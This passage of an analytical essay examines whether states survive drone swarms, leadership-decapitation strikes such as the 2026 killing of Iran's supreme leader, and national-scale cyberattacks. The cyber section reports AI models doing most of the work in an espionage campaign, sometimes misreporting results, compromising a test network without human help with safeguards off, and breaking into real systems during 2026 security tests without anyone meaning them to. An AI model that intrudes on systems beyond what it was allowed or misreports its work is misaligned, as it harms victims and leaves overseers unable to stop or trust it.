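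Autonomous coordination has gone further in trials than in combat. In the United States, uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AI pilot called Hivemind flew in formation for the first time and practised attacking aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The Pentagon is also developing software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Neither system has yet been used against an enemy that jams signals and shoots back.

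### How numbers exhaust a defence

A large enough attack can overwhelm a good defence even if the drones don't coordinate. Suppose a base has 100 interceptors, and each has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the drone it is fired at.

| Incoming drones | How the base uses its 100 interceptors | Average number of drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Two at each drone | 2 |
| 100 | One at each drone | 20 |
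| 200 | One at each of 100 drones | 120 |
| 300 | One at each of 100 drones | 220 |

An attack six times as large gets 110 times as many drones through, because once the defenders run out of interceptors, every additional drone reaches the base.

Decoys let an attacker exploit this cheaply, and Russia mixes them into its raids for this purpose. If 200 of the 300 drones carry no explosives and the defenders can't tell which, about 73 of the 100 armed drones get through. If the defenders can pick out every armed drone, only 20 do. With another 100 interceptors but no way to recognise the decoys, about 47 would still get through, so better recognition software would help this base more.

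Ukraine's drone attacks on Russia have grown quickly. Russia said it shot down 660 drones in one night in June 2026 (AFP's *Russia Says It Shot Down 660 Ukrainian Drones Overnight* (2026)) and 1,336 in an attack in mid-November (AsiaOne's *Russia says its air defences intercept over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026)). The November attack reached 16 regions, hit the Crimea bridge and injured several people (Bishnu J's *Ukraine launches record drone barrage on Russia, Moscow says 1,336 drones intercepted* (2026)). Russia's figures leave out the drones that got through, so nobody can work out what share of them it stopped. If the figures are roughly right, Russia stopped more than eleven times as many drones in that attack as Ukraine used in Spiderweb. Defenders have much more time to stop long-range drones, because the drones have to cross hundreds of kilometres of defended country.

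Defenders are also looking for weapons that don't run out of ammunition. In October 2026 the Pentagon chose four directed-energy weapons to test against drones at American bases, according to *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026). These weapons use lasers or microwaves, so they can keep firing as long as they have power. But a laser that needs five seconds for each drone can destroy only 12 in a minute, and a fast drone may be in range for less than a minute. A microwave beam can disable several drones at once, but only at short range.

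Some of the best protection is much simpler. CSIS recommends stronger hangars, jamming, and constant surveillance of the roads and buildings around bases. A drone with a small charge would have to get through a hangar's roof or door before it could harm the aircraft. Russia could also have cut off mobile data near its bases, which would have left Spiderweb's pilots unable to steer their drones. An attacker would respond by relying more on autonomous drones, but would probably lose some accuracy.

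### Could a swarm disable a whole state?

Spiderweb hit a few airfields. To disable a state, an attacker would have to hit its leaders, military headquarters, air defences, power grid and communications at almost the same time. An attack on that scale would be much harder to keep secret. If the authorities had a 5 per cent chance of finding each hidden truck before the attack, all the trucks would stay hidden 77 per cent of the time if there were five, but less than 1 per cent of the time if there were 100. Finding one truck could also lead the police to the rest.

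An attacker could avoid this problem by launching the drones from its own territory, but they would then need a long range. The more fuel or battery a drone carries, the less explosive it can carry. Small drones are cheap but can't fly far, while larger ones cost more and are easier to see. An enemy can also jam the links that a swarm's drones use to communicate with one another, even if none of them needs a pilot.

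The damage would also have to last. If an attacker must disable 500 electrical substations, each needs five hits, and one drone in five gets through, the first attack takes 12,500 drones. If engineers can restore the substations in ten days, the attacker needs as many again every ten days. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of one of its competitions, enough for about seven weeks at this rate. The attacker would need far fewer if it destroyed large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace. But Ukraine has endured years of raids by hundreds of drones and missiles, many of them aimed at its power grid, and its government still functions.

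A country without electricity or a working army remains independent until another state takes control of it. Iraq sent about 88,000 soldiers to occupy Kuwait. Machines can now do some of the work of soldiers, and *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front line that they increasingly hold. But holding a front means keeping an enemy army out of a strip of land that most civilians have left. An occupier has to govern the people who remain in the country by policing the streets, keeping them supplied with food and finding officials who will obey. Armed drones might let it intimidate a city with fewer soldiers, but they can't do the rest of the work of governing.

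A swarm would be more dangerous as the start of an invasion. Drones hidden near Kuwait's bases in 1990 could have destroyed many of its aircraft and missiles before the Iraqi helicopters arrived. This would have made little difference, since Kuwait fell in two days anyway. Such a strike would matter more against a moderately strong country that expects to hold out for a few weeks while its reserves mobilise and its allies decide whether to help.

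## The 2026 strikes that killed Iran's leader

On the morning of 28 February 2026, Israeli missiles killed Ali Khamenei, who had been Iran's supreme leader since 1989 and commanded its armed forces. The missiles were among the first shots of a joint American and Israeli war on Iran, and dozens of other senior officials died the same day. Iranian forces were firing back within hours, and the country had a new supreme leader nine days later. This suggests that even such a severe blow to a state's leadership may not destroy the state.

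### Commanders killed in bed

Israel had already attacked Iran's commanders in this way in June 2025. At about three in the morning on 13 June, its aircraft and drones hit apartment buildings in Tehran where senior officers and nuclear scientists lived. Several of them died in bed, which makes this the closest modern match to Hobbes's sleeper. The strikes killed Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of staff of the armed forces, and Hossein Salami, who led the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Guards are a second army alongside the regular one and control most of Iran's missiles. Their missile commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, died in an underground headquarters with several of his staff.

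The victims had no warning, but other officers could take over their jobs. Khamenei named a new chief of staff and a new Guards commander the same day. Iran launched about 100 drones within hours, though it took most of the day to fire its first large salvo of ballistic missiles. The deaths of Hajizadeh and his staff probably explain part of that delay, and Israel used the time to bomb launchers. By the end of the 12-day war, Israel had destroyed around 40 per cent of Iran's ballistic missiles, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Killing the commanders didn't stop Iran from fighting, but it probably made the first day's response slower and weaker.

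An enemy can also kill the replacements. Israel killed one of the new commanders, Ali Shadmani, within days. Salami's successor, Mohammad Pakpour, survived the 2025 war but died on the first day of the next one.

### The morning of 28 February

According to unnamed American officials, President Trump vetoed an Israeli plan to kill Khamenei in June 2025. Khamenei was harder to reach after the war that month. He rarely appeared in public, and the bunker under his compound was so deep that the lift took more than five minutes to reach it. The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (2026) reports that the CIA tracked him for months and became more confident about where he went and when.

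Iran could see that a war might be coming. The U.S. Department of War's 2 March briefing, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, describes months and in some cases years of planning. In the 30 days before the attack, the United States moved hundreds of fighters, dozens of refuelling aircraft and two aircraft carriers into position. On 22 February, The New York Times reported that Khamenei and other officials had planned who would manage the country if an enemy killed him. The possible leaders included Ali Larijani, who ran the Supreme National Security Council, and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament.

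American and Israeli officers had planned to kill Iran's top leaders in the opening barrage of their joint war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They changed the timing at the last minute, when Israel learned that a meeting had moved from Saturday evening to Saturday morning. Trump gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. on Friday in Washington, just after midnight on Saturday in Tehran.

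Israel needed to kill Khamenei in the first moments of the war because it feared that he would otherwise move beyond its reach. The Greek newspaper To Vima explains that this meant attacking him before Iran's air defences had been disabled. Israeli F-15s therefore fired from a distance, and some of their missiles left the atmosphere before falling steeply onto the compound. The first missiles hit at about 9:40 a.m. Even if a radar operator had seen them a few minutes earlier, Khamenei would hardly have had time to reach the bunker.

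Iran had weeks of warning that war was likely but almost none of this strike. It could have used those weeks to keep its leaders apart and underground. Instead, Khamenei was at his official residence in daylight while senior officials were meeting. Spinoza's guard failed, although a few simple precautions might have saved Khamenei.

The attack then spread across the country. A US official told Fox News that American and Israeli forces carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Israel separately attacked hundreds more. The two figures are not directly comparable because one target may take several strikes. The Institute for the Study of War lists Pakpour and the defence minister among the dead, along with the head of Khamenei's military office and Ali Shamkhani,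 a senior adviser who had survived a strike on his home in June 2025. CBS reported that at least 40 Iranian leaders had died.

Iran began to retaliate almost at once, according to NDTV's *Why US, Israel Chose Saturday Morning For Strikes On Iran*. It reportedly fired about 170 ballistic missiles that day at Israel and at American bases in the region. Most arrived in groups of two to four, which made them easier to intercept, and at least two hit Israel. The Institute for the Study of War took the small groups as a sign that the strikes on launchers and headquarters were working. Iranian officials meanwhile insisted that Khamenei was alive, and confirmed his death only early on 1 March, so many of the soldiers who fired those missiles can't have known whether their supreme commander was alive.

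### What AI contributed

The clearest official statement about AI came from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war. He said in a video that AI tools could do in seconds some work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reported on 11 March. He didn't name any system. In April he said that his teams had used AI every day, with humans "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

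*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that other senior officials have said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted messages and other data into one view of the battlefield. It identifies possible targets, works out which unit is best placed to hit each one, and suggests a route and weapon. An officer can then use the same screen to choose a target and how to attack it.

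Accounts of the role of Anthropic's language model Claude come from press reports. According to The Washington Post, as summarised by The Decoder, Maven used Claude to suggest hundreds of targets, give their coordinates and rank them by importance. The Guardian reported that Palantir's system also took stocks of weapons into account and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) attributes the claim that Claude was used against Iran to two unnamed sources, and says that the Pentagon has not explained exactly what Claude did. Klare writes that the government has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

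It is less clear that the first day needed AI. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) presents AI as the means of striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours. But Caine said hundreds of the targets were pre-planned, and planners with months to prepare a list don't need software that can produce one in minutes. Cooper described the first day as nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the Iraq war in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). So American forces managed about half as much 23 years earlier, with no language models and fewer precision weapons. With more staff and more time to prepare, they could probably have carried out most of the 2026 opening without AI.

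AI matters more once the prepared list of targets runs out. Maven can use reports of the damage from one attack to produce a new list within minutes. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, the 38th day, or about 340 a day. If preparing each target took an analyst two hours, the work would require 85 people on eight-hour shifts. If AI cut the time to ten minutes, it would require seven. The United States could find 85 analysts if it had to, so the saving would make a bigger difference to a country with a small staff, but it wouldn't give that country the aircraft and missiles to attack 340 targets a day.

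To kill Khamenei, the attackers also had to find him. The United States opened the 2003 Iraq war by bombing a farm near Baghdad where it believed Saddam Hussein was staying, but he wasn't there. In 2026, the attackers knew where their target was. The Washington Examiner's *How the CIA planned the perfect moment to kill Iran’s Khamenei* (2026) attributes this to months of surveillance and a brief opportunity. AI may well have helped. Israeli intelligence officers told the Associated Press after the June 2025 war that AI had helped them search large amounts of data and choose targets. It is harder to judge how much AI contributed to the search for Khamenei, and neither spies nor software could have created the opportunity if he had stayed underground.

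A faster process can also repeat old mistakes. On 28 February an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps still showed it as one. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment said the site had been added to an AI-generated list without enough human supervision, but officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both explanations could be true, because software that relies on an outdated map will repeat its errors unless somebody checks.

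### How Iran replaced its leader

Under Article 111 of Iran's constitution, when a supreme leader dies, the president, the chief justice and one cleric from the Guardian Council, which vets laws and election candidates, take over the leader's duties until a successor is chosen by the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics. The interim council of President Masoud Pezeshkian, Chief Justice Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei and the cleric Alireza Arafi began work on 1 March. The rule would still have worked if one of the three had died as well, because two of the seats belong to whoever holds a particular office and the third can go to any of several clerics.

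The attackers tried to disrupt the choice of a successor. On 3 March they bombed the Assembly's office in Qom, and Israel threatened to kill any successor and anyone who took part in choosing one. The Assembly met online instead. The Guards reportedly pressed its members to choose Khamenei's second son, Mojtaba, who was injured in the strike on the compound. Larijani objected that an online vote was invalid, which delayed the result for several days. The Assembly made its final choice on 8 March and announced Mojtaba early the next morning. The constitution provided a procedure, but the Assembly acted quickly in good part because the Guards, an armed organisation, wanted a quick decision.

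| What Iran lost | What replaced it | Time after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's command of the armed forces | Surviving commanders and units, which fired back | Hours |
| The leader's legal powers | The interim council | About a day |
| A permanent supreme leader | Mojtaba Khamenei | Nine days |
| A leader who appears in public | Nobody so far | More than nine months |

A line of succession protects a state best when the successors are in different places. Suppose an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of killing any one of ten officials. The chance of killing all ten is about 11 per cent (0.8^10) if they are in separate places, but close to 80 per cent if they are in one room, where a single hit might kill them all. For this reason the United States keeps one cabinet member away when the president addresses Congress. Iran's leaders took a serious risk by gathering on 28 February,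 but Pezeshkian, Larijani, Ghalibaf and others survived.

### Why the forces kept fighting

Iran had also organised its forces to fight without orders from Tehran. In 2008 the Guards set up 31 provincial commands, each of which was supposed to continue on its own if an attack cut it off from headquarters, an arrangement Iranian strategists call a mosaic defence. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the first day's launches followed orders given in advance and how many followed new ones. Either way, the launches did not depend on any single headquarters surviving. The missile launchers were also scattered across a large country, and the attackers never found them all.

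Delegation may make units hard to stop, because they can fight without orders. In early March, Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries that Iranian missiles and drones had hit. The Guards' commanders reportedly reacted by pushing the Assembly to finish choosing Mojtaba. The interim council had the leader's legal powers but apparently not his authority over the Guards.

Iran's forces also became much less effective. Caine said on 10 March that Iranian missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent since the start of the war and drone attacks by 83 per cent. The destruction of launchers probably explains more of this than the deaths of commanders. But the decline means that Bull's claim that a state's defence doesn't depend on any one member is truer of Iran's ability to fight than of how well it fought.

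Nobody inside Iran was ready to take over. Axios' *Israel targets Khamenei, top leaders in bid to bring down Iran's regime* (2026) reports that American and Israeli officials described the attack as an attempt to destabilise the government. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said two days later that this was not a "regime-change war", but he also urged Iranians to take their chance. Some Iranians celebrated in the streets, and security forces shot at them. The government also cut off almost all internet access, which made it harder to organise protests. The attackers could bomb police headquarters, but they had no troops in Tehran to occupy the ministries or protect a rival government.

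### When killing a leader works

Research on assassination suggests that Iran's survival was the more likely outcome, because killing an autocrat can change a country but usually doesn't. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, studied 298 attempts to kill national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. It compared the leaders who died with those who survived, because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. A country whose autocrat died was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than one whose autocrat survived. The deaths of democratic leaders made no such difference.

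Studies of armed groups help to explain when losing a leader brings down an organization. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) finds that groups which lose their leader are more likely to collapse, but that the effect weakens as groups age and may disappear after about 20 years. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) finds that large, old and religious groups are especially likely to survive. But Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) finds that governments are more likely to defeat an insurgency after they remove its leader. These results are less at odds than they seem, because many insurgencies are young and depend on one person who has never trained a successor.

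The Islamic Republic was 47 years old in 2026, with a written rule of succession, salaried officials, and a clergy and an army that both wanted it to continue. These findings imply it was a poor target for decapitation. A younger state whose ruler had built the army around his own family might have broken up. The comparison isn't exact, because most of these cases involve one death, whereas the strikes on Iran killed dozens of officials in a day and continued for weeks. But Trump said in June that the war had removed a "first set" and a "second set" of leaders and he was now dealing with a third (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei*, 2026). That suggests Iran had more layers of replacements than the attackers had hoped.

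An attacker also can't choose the dead leader's successor. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026) reports that Mojtaba Khamenei appointed a new group of hardline military commanders in August. If the aim was a more accommodating government, killing the old leader may have made that harder.

### Iran in December 2026

The strike on Khamenei took minutes, but the war has lasted more than nine months, with several pauses. The main bombing campaign ended in early April. In late June, after the United States bombed Iranian missile stores and radar sites and Iran attacked Kuwait and Bahrain, the two sides agreed to stop, according to Iran Herald's *Washington and Tehran to stand down from strikes*. Trump had just threatened that the Islamic Republic "will no longer exist" if the United States had to finish the job. The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026)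 reported that by 12 July he was saying the ceasefire was over, though talks continued.

American forces then spent two weeks bombing targets around the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Trump was leaning towards a return to full-scale war. According to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), Cooper advised that the campaign had greatly weakened Iran's ability to attack ships and that few of its planned targets remained. Trump began to change his mind on a Thursday evening and decided on a halt the next day. Clausewitz and Bull had this sort of pause in mind. The war as a whole has left plenty of time to reconsider, even though the killing of Khamenei left none.

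It is still uncertain who rules Iran. Mojtaba Khamenei neither attended the main ceremonies of his father's funeral in July nor sent a written message (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). Israeli officials believed in August that he was still badly wounded, and former intelligence officials from Iran and Israel thought the Guards might be making the main decisions (Perry, 2026, *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*). Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, sees Mojtaba as consolidating power, even though he communicates only in writing or through deputies. The most important deputy is Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards in the 1980s and now runs the Supreme National Security Council. These accounts may all be partly right, since an injured leader who depends on the Guards could gain power along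 with them.

Whoever is in charge, the state can still act. On 30 November, Rezaei said that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States accepted seven conditions, including an end to its naval blockade of Iran's ports. The Critical Threats Project's *Iran Update, December 1, 2026* (2026) reports that he has also created a staff to work on food, energy and other domestic problems. Those problems are severe, because the war destroyed much industry and the blockade restricts trade. By Hobbes's standard, Iran protects its people much less well than it did a year ago. But it hasn't lost its independence to a foreign power.

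### The seizure of Nicolás Maduro

Eight weeks before the attack on Iran, the United States removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by capturing him. In the early hours of 3 January 2026, American aircraft struck air defences around Caracas while special forces seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. The couple were in New York by that evening to face drug charges. The Media Tip Sheet says that Claude was also used in this raid, but does not say what for.

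The raid left almost everything else in place. Venezuela's supreme court told the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over, and she was sworn in as acting president two days later. The ruling party kept control of the ministries, courts and police, and the army's commanders accepted her. Venezuela therefore had an acting president in less time than the nine days Iran needed to choose a permanent leader.

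However, the new government was much more obedient to Washington than Iran's. Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela for a time, and warned that Rodríguez could fare worse than Maduro if she didn't do what he wanted. Within days he announced that Venezuela would hand over 30 to 50 million barrels of oil and that he would control the money from its sale. The United States had destroyed far less in Venezuela than it later did in Iran, but it got more of what it asked for.

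One reason is probably that Venezuela had little ability to retaliate. Iran could fire missiles at American bases and close a waterway that much of the world depended on. Venezuela relied on oil exports that the US Navy could stop, and its leaders had just seen how easily American forces could reach the presidential residence. After the raid, those leaders also had a reason to cooperate, since they could keep their posts if they did. Iran's new leaders had less reason to expect that, because Israel had promised to kill whoever succeeded Khamenei.

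Venezuela kept its independence in those first weeks by Fazal's definition, because it never formally gave up control of its foreign policy. But it was clearly under another's control by Spinoza's test, because it obeyed out of fear. That test is too strict to show on its own that Venezuela lost its independence, since many small states give way to powerful neighbours without ceasing to be states. After 1945, for example, Finland avoided any foreign policy that might provoke the Soviet Union, but still chose its own governments and ran its own affairs.

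Venezuela under Rodríguez had less freedom than Finland, because a foreign president claimed the right to run it and controlled its main source of income. It would have fully lost its independence if Washington had also begun to choose its ministers and direct its police. Such control may be hard to maintain. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Downes finds that leaders installed by a foreign power often face revolt, because the policies that please that power anger people at home. Rodríguez held high office before the raid, which may have given her more support than an outsider would have had.

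The raid also avoided the main difficulty of conquest, which is governing the country afterward. Iraq had to send an army to take Kuwait and could find hardly anyone there to govern for it. The United States left no occupying army in Venezuela, because the existing officials went on governing and accepted many of its demands. A state that has lost only its leader can still collect taxes and police the streets, and a foreign power that can frighten the next leader may be able to use that government without conquering the country.

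## Cyberattacks on whole countries and the speed of AI agents

A cyberattack leaves a country's officials alive and in their posts, but it can disable the computers they use to collect taxes, pay pensions and run hospitals. The attacker needs no soldiers, and the damage can reach thousands of offices within hours. Attacks on Ukraine and Costa Rica reached national scale before AI agents could break into networks. Both countries survived, partly because of factors that AI agents may weaken.

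### NotPetya in Ukraine

On 27 June 2017, an update to the Ukrainian tax program M.E.Doc carried malicious software into the businesses that used it. The attackers had broken into the developer's servers months earlier. Most Ukrainian firms filed their taxes with M.E.Doc, so the attackers could reach much of the economy through one small company. Ukraine, the United States and Britain have blamed Russia, according to *NotPetya (2017)* in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit.

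The software, now known as NotPetya, looked like ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands money for the key. But there was no usable key, so victims who paid could not recover their files. NotPetya spread between computers without human help. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that it brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

The next day, Satter and Bajak (2017) reported in *Companies, governments assess damage from latest malware (Update)* that the victims included government offices, energy companies, banks, cash machines, petrol stations and supermarkets. Card payments failed on the Kyiv metro, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Hromadske. A senior official later estimated that NotPetya had wiped a tenth of the computers in the country. "The government was dead," the infrastructure minister, Volodymyr Omelyan, told Greenberg.

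The state survived in the sense that matters for Bull's objection. Ministers could still give orders, the army held its lines in the east, and no foreign power gained control of anything. The government announced within a day that it had stopped the attack, although many firms needed days or weeks to rebuild their systems.

NotPetya also spread beyond its makers' control. Fortune's *Cyber Attack Strikes Airports, Banks, and Oil Giants in Russia and Ukraine* (2017) reported on the first day that the attack had hit Russia's biggest oil company and the Danish shipping firm Maersk. About 80 per cent of the affected systems were in Ukraine, but the White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. A government that tries to destroy an enemy with self-spreading software risks harming its own country, which probably runs many of the same programs.

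### Costa Rica and the gang that wanted to overthrow it

The attack on Costa Rica was slower. Conti, a Russian-speaking criminal gang, entered the finance ministry's network around 11 April 2022, copied data for about a week and then encrypted the ministry's systems. It demanded $10 million and later $20 million, but the government refused to pay. By mid-May the attack had affected 27 public bodies, nine of them badly. At the end of the month another gang, Hive, attacked the agency that runs the country's public hospitals and clinics.

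Online tax filing and customs processing stopped. Importers had to use paper forms, and containers piled up at the ports. A common estimate put the losses at $30 million a day, about a sixth of Costa Rica's daily economic output, though much of this trade was presumably delayed rather than lost. Hospitals went back to paper records, tens of thousands of patients missed appointments, and some teachers didn't receive their full pay. The tax and customs systems took about two months to restore.

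In May, Conti announced that it was "determined to overthrow the government by means of a cyber attack". Power in Costa Rica still changed hands through an election. Rodrigo Chaves, whom voters had elected president in April, took office on 8 May as scheduled and declared a national emergency the same day. Conti broke up within weeks, before the tax system was working again.

### Why both states kept working

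People in both countries could do some of the lost work by hand. According to the technology site TechPowerUp, staff at Chernobyl switched radiation monitoring to manual mode after NotPetya infected computers there. Maersk's chairman said the company handled about 80 per cent of its normal volume for ten days with almost no computers. When hackers cut the electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within six hours.

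The protection that paper systems offer against cyberattacks may be shrinking. A customs office can return to paper only if someone still has the forms and remembers how to use them, and a hospital that has never kept paper records may be unable to switch to them.

Both attacks also left most potential targets unharmed. NotPetya ran only on Windows, and by the official's estimate it left nine in ten Ukrainian computers unharmed. Costa Rica has more than 300 public bodies, and Chaves counted 27 as hit. Luck also limited the damage to Maersk. The company lost nearly every copy of the directory that controls access to its network, but one survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the local office offline before NotPetya could reach it.

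Microsoft, Spain, Israel and the United States also helped Costa Rica by sending experts or software, and the United States later gave $25 million to strengthen the country's cyber defences. This help was much easier to find than an army for Kuwait, because nobody had to fight for Costa Rica. But the helpers' own computers were working, and if an attack hit most countries at once, each would be busy with its own repairs.

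### What AI agents have changed

NotPetya spread through a bank's network in 45 seconds without any AI, so AI agents can do little to speed up that stage of an attack. They can speed up the slow work that comes before it, such as getting into a network and finding out what it contains. They can also try something else when a step fails, whereas NotPetya followed fixed instructions and stopped wherever those didn't work.

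In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the spies had to check its output. These details come from Anthropic's own investigation. The campaign stole information but didn't destroy anything.

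The models of December 2026 are far more capable. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates AI models. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network, with strong security and no route that the builders had deliberately left open. Each model had to take control of the research part of the network without human help. The median times and costs come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

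| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The result is unlikely to be a fluke, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in twenty.

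The test was easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off. Automated protection was running on the computers, but no person or AI system was responding to the alarms. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. But the institute thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could have produced better results.

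These models still fail many tasks in other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used tasks on real software and hardware, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, elite.

For an attack on a whole country, the price of a break-in may matter more than its speed. At $168 each, 1,000 attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000, and an attacker with enough computing power could make them all on the same day. Doing the same with human hackers would take hundreds of teams. Attacking real networks with people defending them would cost more, but a government could easily afford ten or a hundred times as much. The necessary models are also becoming more widely available. The Decoder reported that in an earlier test by the same institute, models that anyone can download were about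 seven months behind the best closed ones and much cheaper to run.

The attacks that defenders see are less impressive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little. But the NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness, and good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also easy to detect, though that could change if someone designs them for stealth.

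Avoiding detection would be a serious problem for anyone attacking a whole country, because 1,000 break-ins are much harder to hide than a few. But when one office discovers a break-in, the other 999 are protected only if they hear about it and act before the attacker does.

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* nevertheless warns that the new models' progress changes the risks for every organisation, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years.

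An AI agent can also attack when nobody meant it to. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. One victim was the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. These incidents did limited damage, but Bull's pauses for reconsideration are useless if the people who could call off an attack don't know it has begun.

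### One flaw in many systems

A state can survive the loss of any one soldier because what kills him doesn't also kill the next. But computers that run the same program can often be broken into through the same flaw, just as the Soviet submarines all shared the weakness of being noisy. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw in any one program, the chance of breaking into all of ten banks is one in ten if they share a program, and one in ten billion if each uses a different one.

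Shared software therefore casts doubt on the claim that a state has no single vital part. The tax program M.E.Doc became dangerous to Ukraine because so many organisations had installed it and trusted its updates, even though it was not vital in the ordinary sense, as a power station is.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world by sending its customers a faulty update. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks in many countries at once. Yet they affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, and no government fell or lost control of its territory.

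Cloud services make the problem harder to judge. A large provider can afford much better security than a town council or a small hospital, so moving to the cloud probably makes each of them harder to break into. But one successful attack on the provider could then disable them all at once.

Publishing a repair for a shared flaw also reveals the flaw to attackers, so defenders have to install the repair before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. Suppose 100,000 computers have the flaw, and each week half of those still exposed install the repair. If attackers need two weeks to work out an exploit, 25,000 computers are still exposed. If AI lets them do it in a day, about 91,000 are, even though defenders install the repair at the same rate.

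### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Thousands of different programs share the same few methods of cryptography, the mathematics that protects data. These methods hide messages from outsiders and produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update. A flaw in one method could therefore expose otherwise unrelated systems.

AI systems have begun to find flaws in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a new signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data. Neither attack affected any system in use.

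On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that currently protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies told the US government first and are keeping the details secret. They said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics.

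The official warnings had come three days earlier and seemed to conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares the two American notices of 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that guard sensitive information. In the other, three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The NCSC, which American officials had briefed, also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the mixed messages unsettled the markets.

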